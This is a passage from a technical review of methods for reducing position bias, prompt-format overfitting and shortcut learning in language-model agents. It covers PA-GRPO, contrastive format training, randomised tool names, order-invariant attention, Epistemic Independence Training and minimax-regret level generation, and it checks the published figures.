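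PA-GRPO uses both possible orders when there are two answers. For four options, it uses five of the 24 possible orders: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC and DCBA, where the letters stand for the original options. The first four are cyclic shifts, which put every option in every position once. They also keep most adjacent options in the same order, so B comes straight after A in three of them and never straight before it. Zheng and colleagues added the reverse order to break up such patterns. This makes the positions slightly unbalanced, because D now comes first in two of the five orders, but the correct answer still appears equally often in each position if correct answers are spread equally over the original letters.

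The model gives eight answers to each order, 40 in all. The displayed letter A refers to different content in each order, so the program first translates every answer back to the original option. In the order BCDA, for example, an answer of "A" means the original option B. The reward is then

r = correctness + length and format terms + λ · agreement.

The correctness term is +1 or −1, the length term ±0.1, the format term ±0.3, and λ is normally 1. With two orders, the program pairs the first answer in one order with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on. Both answers in a pair get +1 for agreement if they chose the same content and −1 if they didn't. With four options, the program finds the content that the 40 answers chose most often, and gives +1 to the answers that match it and −1 to the rest. If there is a tie, all 40 get −1.

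PA-GRPO subtracts the mean reward over all orders of the options from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation over those same orders. Ordinary GRPO would compare each answer only with others to the same prompt.

### The mug question in two orders

Suppose the right choice is to clean the mug. In the first order, A is "clean the mug" and B is "put the mug on the shelf", and in the second the texts change places. The model answers twice in each order. Leaving out length and format, the rewards are:

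| Order | Answer | Content | Correctness | Agreement | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | clean | +1 | −1 | 0 | −0.30 |
| First | A | clean | +1 | +1 | 2 | +0.90 |
| Second | A | shelf | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.51 |
| Second | B | clean | +1 | +1 | 2 | +0.90 |

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.66. The first answer is right but gets a negative advantage because its partner in the other order chose the shelf. The second answer is identical but gets +0.90, so the pairing adds some noise. On balance, training still reinforces cleaning in both orders.

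If the model answers A all four times, the totals are 0, 0, −2 and −2, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Under ordinary GRPO, the model would learn nothing from these answers, because the two answers to each prompt earn the same reward. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because subtracting a different average mostly changes how noisy the updates are, not their average direction, and a model nearly certain of A changes only slightly with each update.

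The agreement term can also cancel or outweigh the reward for a correct answer. Suppose most of the 40 answers to a four-option question choose the same wrong option. With λ = 1, each scores −1 + 1 = 0. A right answer in the minority also scores 1 − 1 = 0, so the reward does not favour it. With λ = 2, the wrong majority would score +1 and the right minority −1. When Zheng and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 2, Llama's accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.5 points on all three sets of four-option questions.

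### How much the agreement reward adds

On MT-Bench, where the model judges which of two replies to a user is better, Llama-3.1-8B chose the same reply in both orders 25.2% of the time before training. The figure was 80.6% after ordinary GRPO and 88.0% after PA-GRPO.

According to the appendix, the ordinary GRPO model trained on the same reordered prompts, with the same budget, but treated each one as a separate example. Its figure is therefore not the result of training on a fixed order. Showing several orders and rewarding correct answers was enough to produce most of the improvement.

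Comparing the final 88.0% with the starting 25.2% also exaggerates the effect of training, because the trained model reasoned in writing before answering and the untrained model did not. The untrained model's consistency was already 68.2% when it reasoned first, and the trained model reached 85.5% without reasoning. PA-GRPO therefore added about 60 points to direct answers and about 20 to reasoned ones. Ordinary GRPO's figure is probably for reasoned answers too, since the one example Zheng and colleagues print from such a model includes its reasoning.

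They also tested the two parts of the method separately. The table gives Llama's consistency in per cent. JudgeBench is a harder set of paired answers, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and TinyMMLU is a small sample of MMLU. For GPQA and TinyMMLU, consistency is the share of all 24 orders in which the model chose its most frequent answer.

| Training | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | GPQA | TinyMMLU |
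|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct answers | 25.2 | 34.8 | 40.0 | 68.9 |
| None, reasoned answers | 68.2 | 48.5 | 53.9 | 74.3 |
| Ordinary GRPO on several orders | 80.6 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 77.9 |
| With the agreement reward | 83.1 | 56.5 | 56.4 | 78.8 |
| With the advantage over all orders | 84.2 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 79.4 |
| With both (PA-GRPO) | 88.0 | 58.3 | 57.2 | 81.9 |

Each part helps a little by itself, and combining them helps more. The benefit was smaller for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, whose consistency on MT-Bench rose from 83.4% to 90.6% with ordinary GRPO and to 91.6% with PA-GRPO. On GPQA, the trained Llama model made its usual choice in 57.2% of option orders but was right only 32.1% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

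After training on all 24 orders of the options, Llama's most frequent answer was right on 77% of TinyMMLU questions, up from 75%, but the training took nearly five times as much computation. Zheng and colleagues reasonably decided that the gain didn't justify the extra computation.

### Position bias after the training

PA-GRPO's training shuffles the option texts among fixed letters, so it never separates position from label. To see which bias remained, Zheng and colleagues also tested the trained Llama model by changing the letters without moving the texts, and by moving each text together with its letter.

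| Consistency after PA-GRPO (%) | Only the letters change | Only the order changes | Texts move between fixed letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 92.2 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
| JudgeBench | 79.0 | 45.5 | 58.3 |
| PreferenceBench | 62.8 | 66.9 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 95.6 | 91.9 | 92.9 |

On JudgeBench, the model was fairly insensitive to letters but still sensitive to order. Its score of 45.5% is below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it tended to choose the same position when the answers were swapped. This is a concern for agents that act on text, because their action lists often have no letters. The separate tests were not run on the untrained model, so it isn't clear whether, or by how much, PA-GRPO reduced the position bias.

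The problem was different on PreferenceBench, another set of paired answers, where consistency was high in the arrangement used for training but more than 20 points lower in both of the others. Accuracy also fell, from 86.2% to about 75%. The model's ability to ignore order seems to depend partly on the layout it was trained on, and starting the list with B may have caused errors.

The JudgeBench result for the test with fixed letters needs caution because the reported figures are inconsistent. With two options, accuracy should equal the share of pairs that the model gets right in both orders, plus half the share in which its choice changes. This gives 32.4 + 20.9 = 53.3%, but the reported accuracy is 57.1%. The results of the two separate tests are consistent with this formula.

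### From single questions to an action list

This method would be harder to use on a household agent. With three dozen actions, the cyclic shifts alone would take 36 prompts per game step, or 288 answers at eight per prompt. Two random orders would take only two prompts. They would balance the positions only on average, but an agreement reward could still discourage choosing by position.

The agent's attempts also soon diverge. It goes to the sink in one and to a cabinet in another, so the attempts no longer provide several answers to the same situation. To get those, the trainer would have to save a situation and prompt the agent with it again, with the list in a different order.

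A step usually has no single right action to reward. If a mug could be in either of two cabinets, an agent that tries a different one when the options are reordered hasn't made a mistake. A reward for choosing the same action in both orders would penalise this harmless variety and might make the agent explore less. It would be safer to use the reward only where one action is clearly better, though someone would then have to identify those steps.

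### Varying the prompt format in text games

Aissi and colleagues tried randomisation on agents that played through whole episodes in two environments. BabyAI-Text is a grid in which the agent turns, walks and picks things up. TWC-Medium is a TextWorld game in which the agent puts two or three misplaced household objects where they belong.

They wrote the same information in four formats. The first put the possible actions, goal, observation and inventory on separate lines, in that order. The second reordered these sections, the third enclosed them in tags, and the fourth used running prose. They then trained each model with PPO in one of three ways: on the first format alone, on all four, or on the first format with an extra loss that compared the model's internal representations of all four.

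The extra loss is a contrastive loss, which pulls some representations together and pushes others apart. For two formats of one situation and a second, different situation, it is

max(0, D_same − D_different + 1),

where D_same is the squared distance between the representations of the same situation in different formats, and D_different is the squared distance between different situations. If D_same is 3 and D_different is 0.5, the loss is 3.5. It falls to zero once different situations are at least 1 farther apart than different formats. The model earns reward only on the first format, but this loss teaches it that the others describe the same thing.

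After training on one format, both of the smaller models went from at most 45% success on the household game to more than 90% in that format. In another format, success could be more than 30 points lower. One agent trained on the line-by-line format went back and forth between two actions four times when given tags, then continued with the task.

The table gives the average success rate over the four formats for two sizes of the Flan-T5 language model.

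| Game and model size | Before training | One format | Four formats | One format plus contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, 78 million | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Household, 780 million | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Grid, 78 million | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Grid, 780 million | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

A fifth format, which none of the agents had trained on, used new section names in a different order. On the household game, the smallest model succeeded 77% of the time after training on four formats and 92% with the contrastive loss. The 780-million-parameter model succeeded 80% and 86% of the time, and GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, 66% and 76%.

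The representations may explain the difference. In the smallest model, the representations of two different situations in the same format had a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means they point in the same direction), while those of the same situation in two formats had a similarity of only 0.38. Training on four formats barely changed either figure, so the agent had apparently learned to play the game separately in each format. With the contrastive loss, the similarity across formats rose to 0.81.

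The remedy wasn't reliable on the grid. The 780-million-parameter model did slightly better with plain training on four formats, the smallest model still varied widely between formats, and GPT-Neo did worse on the prose version.

Aissi and colleagues call this dependence on format "prompt overfitting", and they also found it in larger models. Llama 7B succeeded 90% of the time in its training format and 72% to 79% in the others. The researchers trained the larger models on only one format because of the cost, so the results don't show whether the remedies work at that size.

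In the published example prompts, the list of possible actions appears in different places, but the order of the actions within the list stays the same. The trial is therefore good evidence that agents overfit to a prompt's layout and that variety helps, but it doesn't test whether agents favour certain positions in the list.

### Irrelevant text and a larger model

Researchers test most reward-trained agents on games that look like their training games, as *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) points out, so there is less evidence about how agents handle a changed interface. Liu, Guan and colleagues ran a related trial with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026). They trained it on one environment at a time and tested it on others. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to the observations, such as a description of a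 monitor showing a shopping page in an ALFWorld room.

The table shows each agent's average success in the three environments it hadn't trained on. The agents started from a model already trained on recorded games.

| Training environment | Before reward training | After ordinary training | After training with irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| WebShop | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
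| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

Reward training made the agents worse at everything outside their training environment. Adding irrelevant text removed nearly all of this loss for the WebShop agent but little of it for the ALFWorld agent, whose performance on ALFWorld itself also fell by four points. Liu and colleagues found that too much added text made the tasks hard to learn, and they suggest increasing the amount until success on the training environment starts to fall.

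This suggests that the benefit of randomising a prompt depends heavily on the environment, even with the same model and method. It isn't a replication of the format trial, because the layout stays the same and the test environments need different skills.

### Tool names as random strings

Names are another cue that a trainer can randomise. A model that learned to call a function named "fetch_data" to read a database may still call it when that name belongs to a different function. In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of functions and their parameters with random strings during supervised training. They left the descriptions readable and updated the correct answers with the new names, so the model had to find the right function by its description.

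Lin and colleagues compared Hammer with xLAM, a family of tool-calling models trained on largely the same data with the ordinary names. When both were trained from the same kind of 7-billion-parameter model, Hammer averaged 74.9 over five tests and xLAM averaged 67.7. The score counts both the choice of function and the arguments. Hammer did much better on some tests but worse on API-Bank. The difference in scores may not be due only to the names, because Lin and colleagues also added 7,500 examples in which no function on the list was suitable and the right answer was to call none.

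A separate test with a smaller model varied only the share of examples with random names. A larger share slowed learning on the training task but improved results on a different task. Using more random names therefore makes sense if the model will have to use unfamiliar tools, but not if it will always use the same few.

Replacing action names with random strings requires good descriptions of the actions. In a text game, "clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1" is both the action's name and its only description, so replacing it would leave the agent with no description of the action. A developer could instead vary the wording, as in the renaming tests of Gu and colleagues, or provide a short explanation of each command.

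### Models that ignore the order by design

Randomisation encourages a model to ignore order, but changes to the model's attention can guarantee that it does. Both the causal mask and the positional encoding have to change, because order enters a transformer through both, as the theory section described.

In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) remove position bias without any training. Their method, PINE, lets every document in a set attend to all the others, while the words inside each document keep their normal order. It then measures how relevant the documents are to each other without using their positions, and assigns new positions that put the most relevant ones closest. They prove that the output can't depend on the documents' original order.

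They tested PINE on judging pairs of reasoning answers. Llama-3-70B scored 87.8% when the right answer was first, 80.3% when it was second, and 87.6% with PINE. They report a gain of 8.7 points over randomly ordered pairs, but the score for those pairs was 78.9%, lower than in either fixed order. It should fall between the two. Compared with the midpoint of the fixed orders, the gain is 3.6 points. For Llama-3-8B, it is only 0.2 points (73.4% against 73.2%). PINE removes the dependence on order, but its benefit to accuracy is less certain.

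The method took about twice as long as normal to compare two answers and eight times as long to answer a question from 20 documents, though Wang and colleagues hadn't optimised the code. With 20 documents, it was also two points less accurate on average than the ordinary model.

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) describes a version that needs fine-tuning but adds no comparable delay. All the options start from the same position number, and the words in one option can't attend to those in another, so the model compares the options only when it writes its answer. The options can't be labelled with letters or numbers, because these would reintroduce an order.

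On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, an ordinary fine-tuned Gemma 2B averaged 55.2% accuracy over all orders of the answer options, but it got only 23.7% of the questions right in every order. Set-LLM scored 57.8% on both measures, or 65.0% with some extra training on general instructions. Larger models gained less. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.3%, while the share it got right in every order tested rose from 77.9% to 85.3%.

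Rounding errors can break the guarantee, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. Egressy and Stühmer therefore ran their tests at 32-bit precision, which is slower than the 16-bit precision they used for training. The alternative is to run an ordinary model on every order of the options and take a vote. That gave similar accuracy in many of their tests, but it takes 24 runs for four options and is impossible for three dozen.

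An agent built this way couldn't learn to take the first action on the list, however reliable that cue was in training. It could still learn other shortcuts, such as favouring a certain verb. It also wouldn't choose fairly between equally good tools, because a slight preference for one provider's description would decide every choice, whatever the order of the list.

The developer also has to specify which parts of the prompt have no meaningful order. In one test, Egressy and Stühmer removed all information about word order, and accuracy on the science questions fell to 32.1%. In a household game, the action list could be an unordered set, but the agent's move history couldn't, since it matters whether the agent washed a mug before or after putting it away.

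### When the order is informative

Some lists have an order that an agent ought to use. Suppose a search returns ten products, and the right one comes first 40% of the time and in each of the other nine places about 6.7% of the time. If the first and sixth products look equally suitable, the first is six times as likely to be right. Even if the descriptions favour the sixth by three to one, the first is still twice as likely. An agent trained on shuffled results would treat the equally suitable products as a tie, and when the descriptions favoured the sixth, it would choose the sixth and be wrong more often than not.

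Shuffling ALFWorld's alphabetical list takes away no information, because its order follows entirely from the text of the commands. A search engine, however, may rank products using sales figures or past clicks that the agent never sees, so shuffling those results does lose information. Wang and colleagues limit PINE to documents whose order isn't supposed to matter, which would exclude such search results.

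A developer can shuffle the products without losing the search ranking by writing each product's rank next to it, for example "search rank 1". The agent then has to read the rank like any other feature, and training gives it no reason to prefer the top line of a list without ranks. It could still rely on rank too much. If the shop starts selling its top places to advertisers, an agent that used to find the right product by its rank will choose whichever seller paid the most.

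## Trials of adversarial variants and conflicting cues

Unlike shuffling alone, adversarial training discourages a position habit in an agent that can't read, because it uses cases in which the shortcut lowers the agent's reward. A developer can build these cases by hand, for example by always listing a wrong action first, or use a program to search for them.

If the correct option always comes second, the two-option agent with a position weight of 4 and no ability to read has a gradient of −0.018 on that weight instead of zero. Its positional bias therefore starts to weaken before it has learned to read.

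### When the cue is always wrong

But the gradient stays negative after the weight has fallen to zero, so further training leads the agent to take the second option. The same applies to any cue that points to one of two options. The table shows the reward per prompt for three simple policies if a right answer is worth 1, and the gradient on the cue for an agent that starts with no preference.

| How often the cue is right | Follow it | Ignore it and guess | Oppose it | Gradient on the cue |
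|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.20 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 |

When there are two options, an agent can identify the correct one from a cue that is always wrong as reliably as from one that is always right. If the cue is right 50% of the time, the agent gains nothing by following or opposing it.

With n options, a cue predicts nothing about the answer only if it is right 1/n of the time. In a four-option question, following a cue that is right half the time earns 0.5 on average, while guessing at random earns 0.25.

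### A crowd that is right half the time

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, based a training method called Epistemic Independence Training (EIT) on this principle. They turned exam questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, into choices between one right and one wrong option. After the options they added an invented consensus, such as "90% of people believe option X is better". This consensus was right in half the questions and wrong in the other half.

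Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B were trained with GRPO on 4,637 questions in maths, physics, law and chemistry. The validation set had 246 more questions from those subjects, and the test set had 432 from biology, computer science, economics and health.

The reward has three terms, each meant to block a different failure:

- The format term gives 0.1 for written reasoning followed by a readable answer, so the model can't escape grading with garbled output.
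- The accuracy term gives 1 for a right answer, so the model can't succeed by contradicting the crowd at random.
- The independence term depends on the crowd. If the crowd is wrong, the model gets +0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for following the crowd. If the crowd is right, a wrong answer costs 0.3 and a right one earns no bonus. This is meant to stop the model from always following the crowd.

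Leaving out the format term, the totals are:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The crowd is wrong | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| The crowd is right | 1.0 | −0.3 |

### The reward favours opposing the crowd

Under this reward, a model that knows nothing does better by always opposing the crowd than by guessing, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that the best policy must ignore the cue. Always opposing the crowd averages (1.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.60, guessing averages 0.425, and always following the crowd averages (−0.5 + 1.0)/2 = 0.25. The cue is right half the time, but mistakes carry a larger penalty when the crowd is wrong.

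A model earns the most by taking the crowd's option only when it is at least 61% sure that the option is right. Dropping the independence term would make the reward neutral, as would raising the penalty for wrongly opposing the crowd from 0.3 to 1.0, twice the size of the other bonus.

The imbalance may still be useful. For the agent with a habit weight of 4 that can't read, a balanced cue with a plain accuracy reward gives a gradient of zero on the habit, as shuffling does. The EIT reward gives −0.006, which slightly weakens the habit. The ablations are consistent with this. With accuracy as the only reward, the results were about the same as before training. When the researchers removed only the independence term, the share of questions on which a wrong crowd left the answer unchanged was 65.8%, compared with 80.0% for the full method and 63.6% for the untrained model. Balancing the cue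 prevents a new shortcut, but the lopsided penalty seems to account for most of the reduction in the old one here.

This depends on how GRPO normalizes rewards. The published algorithm only subtracts the group's mean. If it also divided by the group's standard deviation, nearly all of the independence term would cancel when there are two options, because all right answers to a question earn the same reward, and so do all wrong answers.

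Another ablation used only questions on which the crowd was wrong. Qwen3-4B then kept its answer against a wrong crowd 84.2% of the time, slightly more than with the balanced data. But when the crowd was right, it kept its answer only 71.2% of the time, down from 90.4%, as one would expect if it had learned to oppose the crowd.

### Results on the trained cue and on new ones

Wang and colleagues trained only on the crowd cue but also tested three others. An authority cue attaches an expert's recommendation to an option, a distraction adds an irrelevant fact (for example that someone collects stamps), and the position test changes which option comes first. The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the test set in per cent. The "prompt" column shows results for the untrained model when instructed to resist such influences. The supervised model learned from examples of sound reasoning about questions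 with the crowd cue.

| | Untrained | Prompt | Supervised | EIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 77.0 | 75.4 | 82.0 | 84.4 |
| Crowd right | 83.8 | 73.4 | 85.2 | 91.9 |
| Crowd wrong | 70.1 | 64.9 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Authority right | 82.5 | 81.2 | 85.9 | 87.9 |
| Authority wrong | 73.1 | 65.6 | 74.2 | 75.6 |
| Distraction "right" | 78.8 | 83.6 | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| Distraction "wrong" | 45.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 85.0 |
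| Right answer first | 93.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 | 90.4 |
| Right answer second | 47.7 | 49.2 | 75.0 | 40.9 |

Accuracy against a wrong crowd rose by 13.2 points, but accuracy without any cue also rose by 7.4 points, so about half of the gain may come from the model answering the questions better in general. The smaller model's results are cleaner evidence because its accuracy without a cue barely moved (84.3% to 85.1%), while its accuracy against a wrong crowd rose from 68.3% to 78.4%.

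The crowd has less influence on Qwen3-4B after training, but the model hasn't learned to oppose it, despite the reward. Its performance is still 8.6 points higher when the crowd is right than when the crowd is wrong, down from 13.7 before training.

Transfer to authority was mixed. The gap between right and wrong authorities shrank from 14.8 points to 3.7 for the smaller model but grew from 9.4 to 12.3 for Qwen3-4B, so the larger model relied on authority no less than before. In a separate test, a true expert endorsement raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 7.3 points before training and 12.7 after. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model checks claims instead of rejecting them all, but a more deferential model would show the same increase.

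The 39-point gain on distractions is the largest in the study and the least trustworthy. The untrained model's two distraction scores are identical on the validation and test sets, although the questions differ, so one pair may be a copying error. It is also unclear how a fact about stamp collecting can point to a right or wrong option.

The results conflict on position, the cue that matters most for an agent choosing from a list. On the validation set, which covered familiar subjects, Qwen3-4B scored 92.3% when the right answer came first and 41.0% when it came second. Training against one cue in the text changed these scores to 87.8% and 63.0%, halving the gap. On the test set, which covered new subjects, the gap grew from 45.5 to 49.5 points. The published test figures match fractions of 44, so the fall in test accuracy from 47.7% to 40.9% may amount to only three questions. At best, the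 training weakened position bias only on familiar subjects.

The supervised model's results can't resolve this either. Its two position scores are identical on both question sets and both model sizes, so they are probably averages over the two positions.

### Other ways to use the same data

The supervised Qwen3-4B scored within three points of EIT when the crowd was wrong, but almost seven points below it when the crowd was right. Its written reasoning was much worse than EIT's. In 50 sampled answers, it used phrases about thinking independently 89% of the time, compared with 72% for EIT, but carried out an explicit check only 12% of the time, compared with 91%. When asked for the smallest perfect square with three different prime factors, it wrote that popular opinion should not sway it, then chose 100 without factorising any numbers. The correct answer was 900. Supervised training reduced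 the smaller model's accuracy without any cue to 52.1%, close to guessing.

GroupDRO and invariant risk minimisation, which both treated questions with and without the cue as separate groups, did nearly as well as EIT. When the cue said that a crowd favoured a wrong option, GroupDRO kept its answer unchanged 74.0% of the time, invariant risk minimisation 76.2%, and EIT 80.0% (78.2% on average over three training seeds). When the cue said that an authority favoured a wrong option, invariant risk minimisation had the highest rate, 74.7%, compared with 72.9% for EIT. With 432 questions, differences of two points mean little. Wang and colleagues count it as an advantage that EIT needs no group labels, but its reward requires knowing which option the cue supports and whether that option is right, which is more information than whether a cue is present.

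The method also helped Llama-3.2-3B, a model from another family. Its accuracy when the crowd was wrong rose from 25.4% to 38.7%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Letting an adversary pick the levels

EIT only works on a cue that the developer has already identified. Minimax-regret training instead searches for situations in which the agent does badly, whatever the cause. A policy's regret in a level is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible:

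G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V(π, θ) is the expected reward of policy π in level θ. An adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them to bring its highest regret down. Regret works better here than a low score, because an adversary looking for low scores could fill the training with impossible levels. In an impossible level every policy scores zero, so the regret is zero too.

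In the two-option case, an agent that can't read and takes the first option with probability *f* has a regret of 1 − *f* when the correct option is first and *f* when it is second. If *f* is 0.982, the adversary supplies lists with the correct option second. If the agent then shifts to the second option, the adversary puts the correct option first. The non-reading agent's lowest worst-case regret is 0.5, at *f* = 0.5, whereas an agent that reads can reach zero regret. The adversary thus penalises both the old shortcut and its opposite, without anyone setting the cue's reliability to 50%.

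*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, proves two theorems about goal misgeneralization. A level is "exposing" if following the wrong goal there can reduce total reward by more than some amount C, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average reward and stops within ε of the best possible average. If exposing levels make up no more than a share ε of the training levels, then some policy that ordinary training could accept pursues the wrong goal. If exposing levels make up a share β of the levels after training, that policy's average reward on those later levels falls more than βC short of the best possible. For example, if ε is 1%, β is 100% and C is 0.5, a policy with an almost perfect training score could lose half the available reward later. The theorem does not establish how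 often this happens.

By the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also earns within ε of the best possible reward after any change in the mix of levels. This holds if the adversary can produce every level the agent will later face, the reward is correct in all of them, and the adversary always finds the worst mix. If the adversary finds a mix that is only close to the worst, the guarantee weakens in proportion.

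The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the full state of its level. Text games hide part of the state, so even the best agent opens some empty cabinets before it finds a mug. The guarantee then has to allow for the regret that no policy can avoid.

### Rare levels and bad estimates

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a mouse in three kinds of maze, represented as image-like grids without text. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, so the mouse may learn to go to the dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests and may learn to collect more keys than it can use.

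The share of exposing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%. Agents trained on a fixed random mix needed about 10% in the first and third mazes and about 1% in the second to learn the right goal. In the first maze, agents trained with any version of the adversary learned it at 1%, and some versions worked with even fewer exposing levels.

One adversary stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them, but it can store only levels it has already drawn from the random mix. A second adversary, called ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels. Both failed when exposing levels became too rare. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into an exposing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL prevented the failure even if the original mix had no exposing levels.

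Regret is also hard to measure, because the best possible score is normally unknown. The practical estimate was the highest score the agent had ever achieved in the level minus its current average. With keys and chests, this estimate was so inaccurate that ACCEL's agents did worse than those trained on the random mix. The exposing levels had only three chests, so the agent seldom reached a high score by luck, and the estimate of regret was too low. When ACCEL used the true maximum, which a program calculated for each maze, it succeeded in all three mazes at every share above zero.

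An agent that almost always takes the first option would cause the same problem. If it has never tried the second option in a particular list, its best score on that list is zero, so its estimated regret is also zero, and the adversary discards the list that would reveal this bias.

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) propose a regret estimate that finds difficult levels more reliably, especially in large environments. For language models, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several systems that build their own training environments, including one that writes them as code. Nobody seems to have used a regret-seeking adversary to stop an agent that acts on text descriptions from relying on order as a shortcut.

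### Agents trained on decoys and misleading names

Researchers working with text agents in 2026 have mostly used prepared lists of changes instead of searching for them. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B to call tools, with about 4,000 examples covering 16 kinds of change. Some changes reworded the text or added typing errors. Others added a decoy tool, usually with the same name as the right one, or a tool whose name suggested a low price but whose description gave a high one. The table compares this model's accuracy, in per cent, with that of a model trained on the unaltered examples.

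| Test | Before training | Ordinary examples | Altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60.8 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| Decoy tools | 41.3 | 49.5 | 49.6 |
| Misleading names, prices or speeds | 16.2 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| First call fails | 37.1 | 32.3 | 41.2 |

Training on decoys did not improve performance on them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model is too small to distinguish between tools with the same name. A model trained only on the other changes reached 23.0% on misleading information, which suggests that most of the gain there came from training on it.

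The last row shows that the model gave up less often after an error, which is surprising because the altered examples included no failing calls. But ordinary training had lowered this score from 37.1% to 32.3%, so part of the gain only restores the model's earlier performance.

A decoy can also create a position shortcut. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) trained the same kind of model with neutral tool names such as "function_01". They then asked it to use the cheaper or faster of two otherwise equivalent tools and varied which tool came first.

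| Training | Right tool first | Worse tool first |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered tool lists | 59.7 | 32.4 |
| One near-copy added, no shuffling | 70.8 | 16.5 |
| Shuffling, no copies | 36.3 | 59.9 |
| An inferior copy of every tool, shuffled | 60.5 | 46.9 |

Adding a near-copy without shuffling widened the gap between the two orders from 27 points to 54. The agent could probably identify the added tool by its position and reject it without reading its description. Shuffling alone reversed the preference, perhaps because the agent never had to choose between near-identical tools in training, so nothing corrected whatever preference it had in such cases. Adding inferior copies in random positions worked best, but still left a gap of almost 14 points.

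The last three rows also include the method's main novelty, a penalty for changing the agent's choice when only the presentation changes. The penalty compares the probabilities that the agent gives to corresponding tools in two versions of the prompt. The program that renames the tools keeps track of which tool is which, so it can match them even when the correct answer has a new name. With the shuffled copies, the penalty added only 1.9 points, so most of the benefit came from the altered lists.

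The gains didn't clearly carry over to longer tasks. In conversations with a simulated shop customer, Qwen3.5-4B scored 57.3 after this training and 66.7 after ordinary training. These results were not broken down by tool order.

Tajdini and colleagues also used the penalty in supervised training of an agent from the AgentLM family, whose scores collapsed in Gu and colleagues' renaming tests. Before this training, renaming WebShop's "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" cut the agent's score from 78.9 to 5.5. After it, the agent scored 76.0 with the new names. When the two original names were swapped, so that each suggested the other action, the agent scored zero both with and without the penalty training.

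### Practice with failing actions

The effect of training on failures depends heavily on how many failures agents encounter. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that agents coped with occasional random tool errors during training, but that a 10% error rate slowed learning and lowered test scores. In *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), agents trained with ambiguous instructions and faulty tool feedback improved in both noisy and clean tests. Most of the improvement disappeared without the method's control over how noise is introduced. *Bench2Robust* (2026) describes PALADIN, an approach that trains agents on recordings containing failures and examples of how to recover.

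None of these trials tests option order in a multi-step text environment. Chen and Chen added decoys and failing actions to ALFWorld, but only to test agents that were already trained. The closest training experiment in such games, by Liu, Lin and colleagues (described with the audits), changed the task but not the order of the actions.

Renaming commands in a trial could accidentally change their order. Gu and colleagues replaced ALFWorld's "take" with "grab". If the command list stays alphabetical, this would move the command from near the end towards the middle, so a lower score could come from the new word or the new position.

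### What each method requires

| Method | What the developer must supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced conflicting cue | The cue, the option it supports and the right answer | Other cues keep their influence |
| Penalty on needless tool calls | A judge for every call | The judge's mistakes enter the reward |
| Altered tool lists | Changes that leave the task intact, and a record of which tools correspond | A careless change adds a new cue |
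| Regret-seeking adversary | A source of exposing levels, a correct reward in them and an estimate of the best score | It misses rare levels and trusts bad estimates |

An adversarial search adds little when the cue is the order of an action list, because the developer already knows about that cue and can easily change it. The search would be more useful for finding habits that nobody has thought to test, such as always looking in the kitchen first. TextWorld would suit such a search better than ALFWorld's fixed set of training tasks because it generates new games automatically. Even in TextWorld, the search could find only shortcuts that fail in some game the generator can produce.
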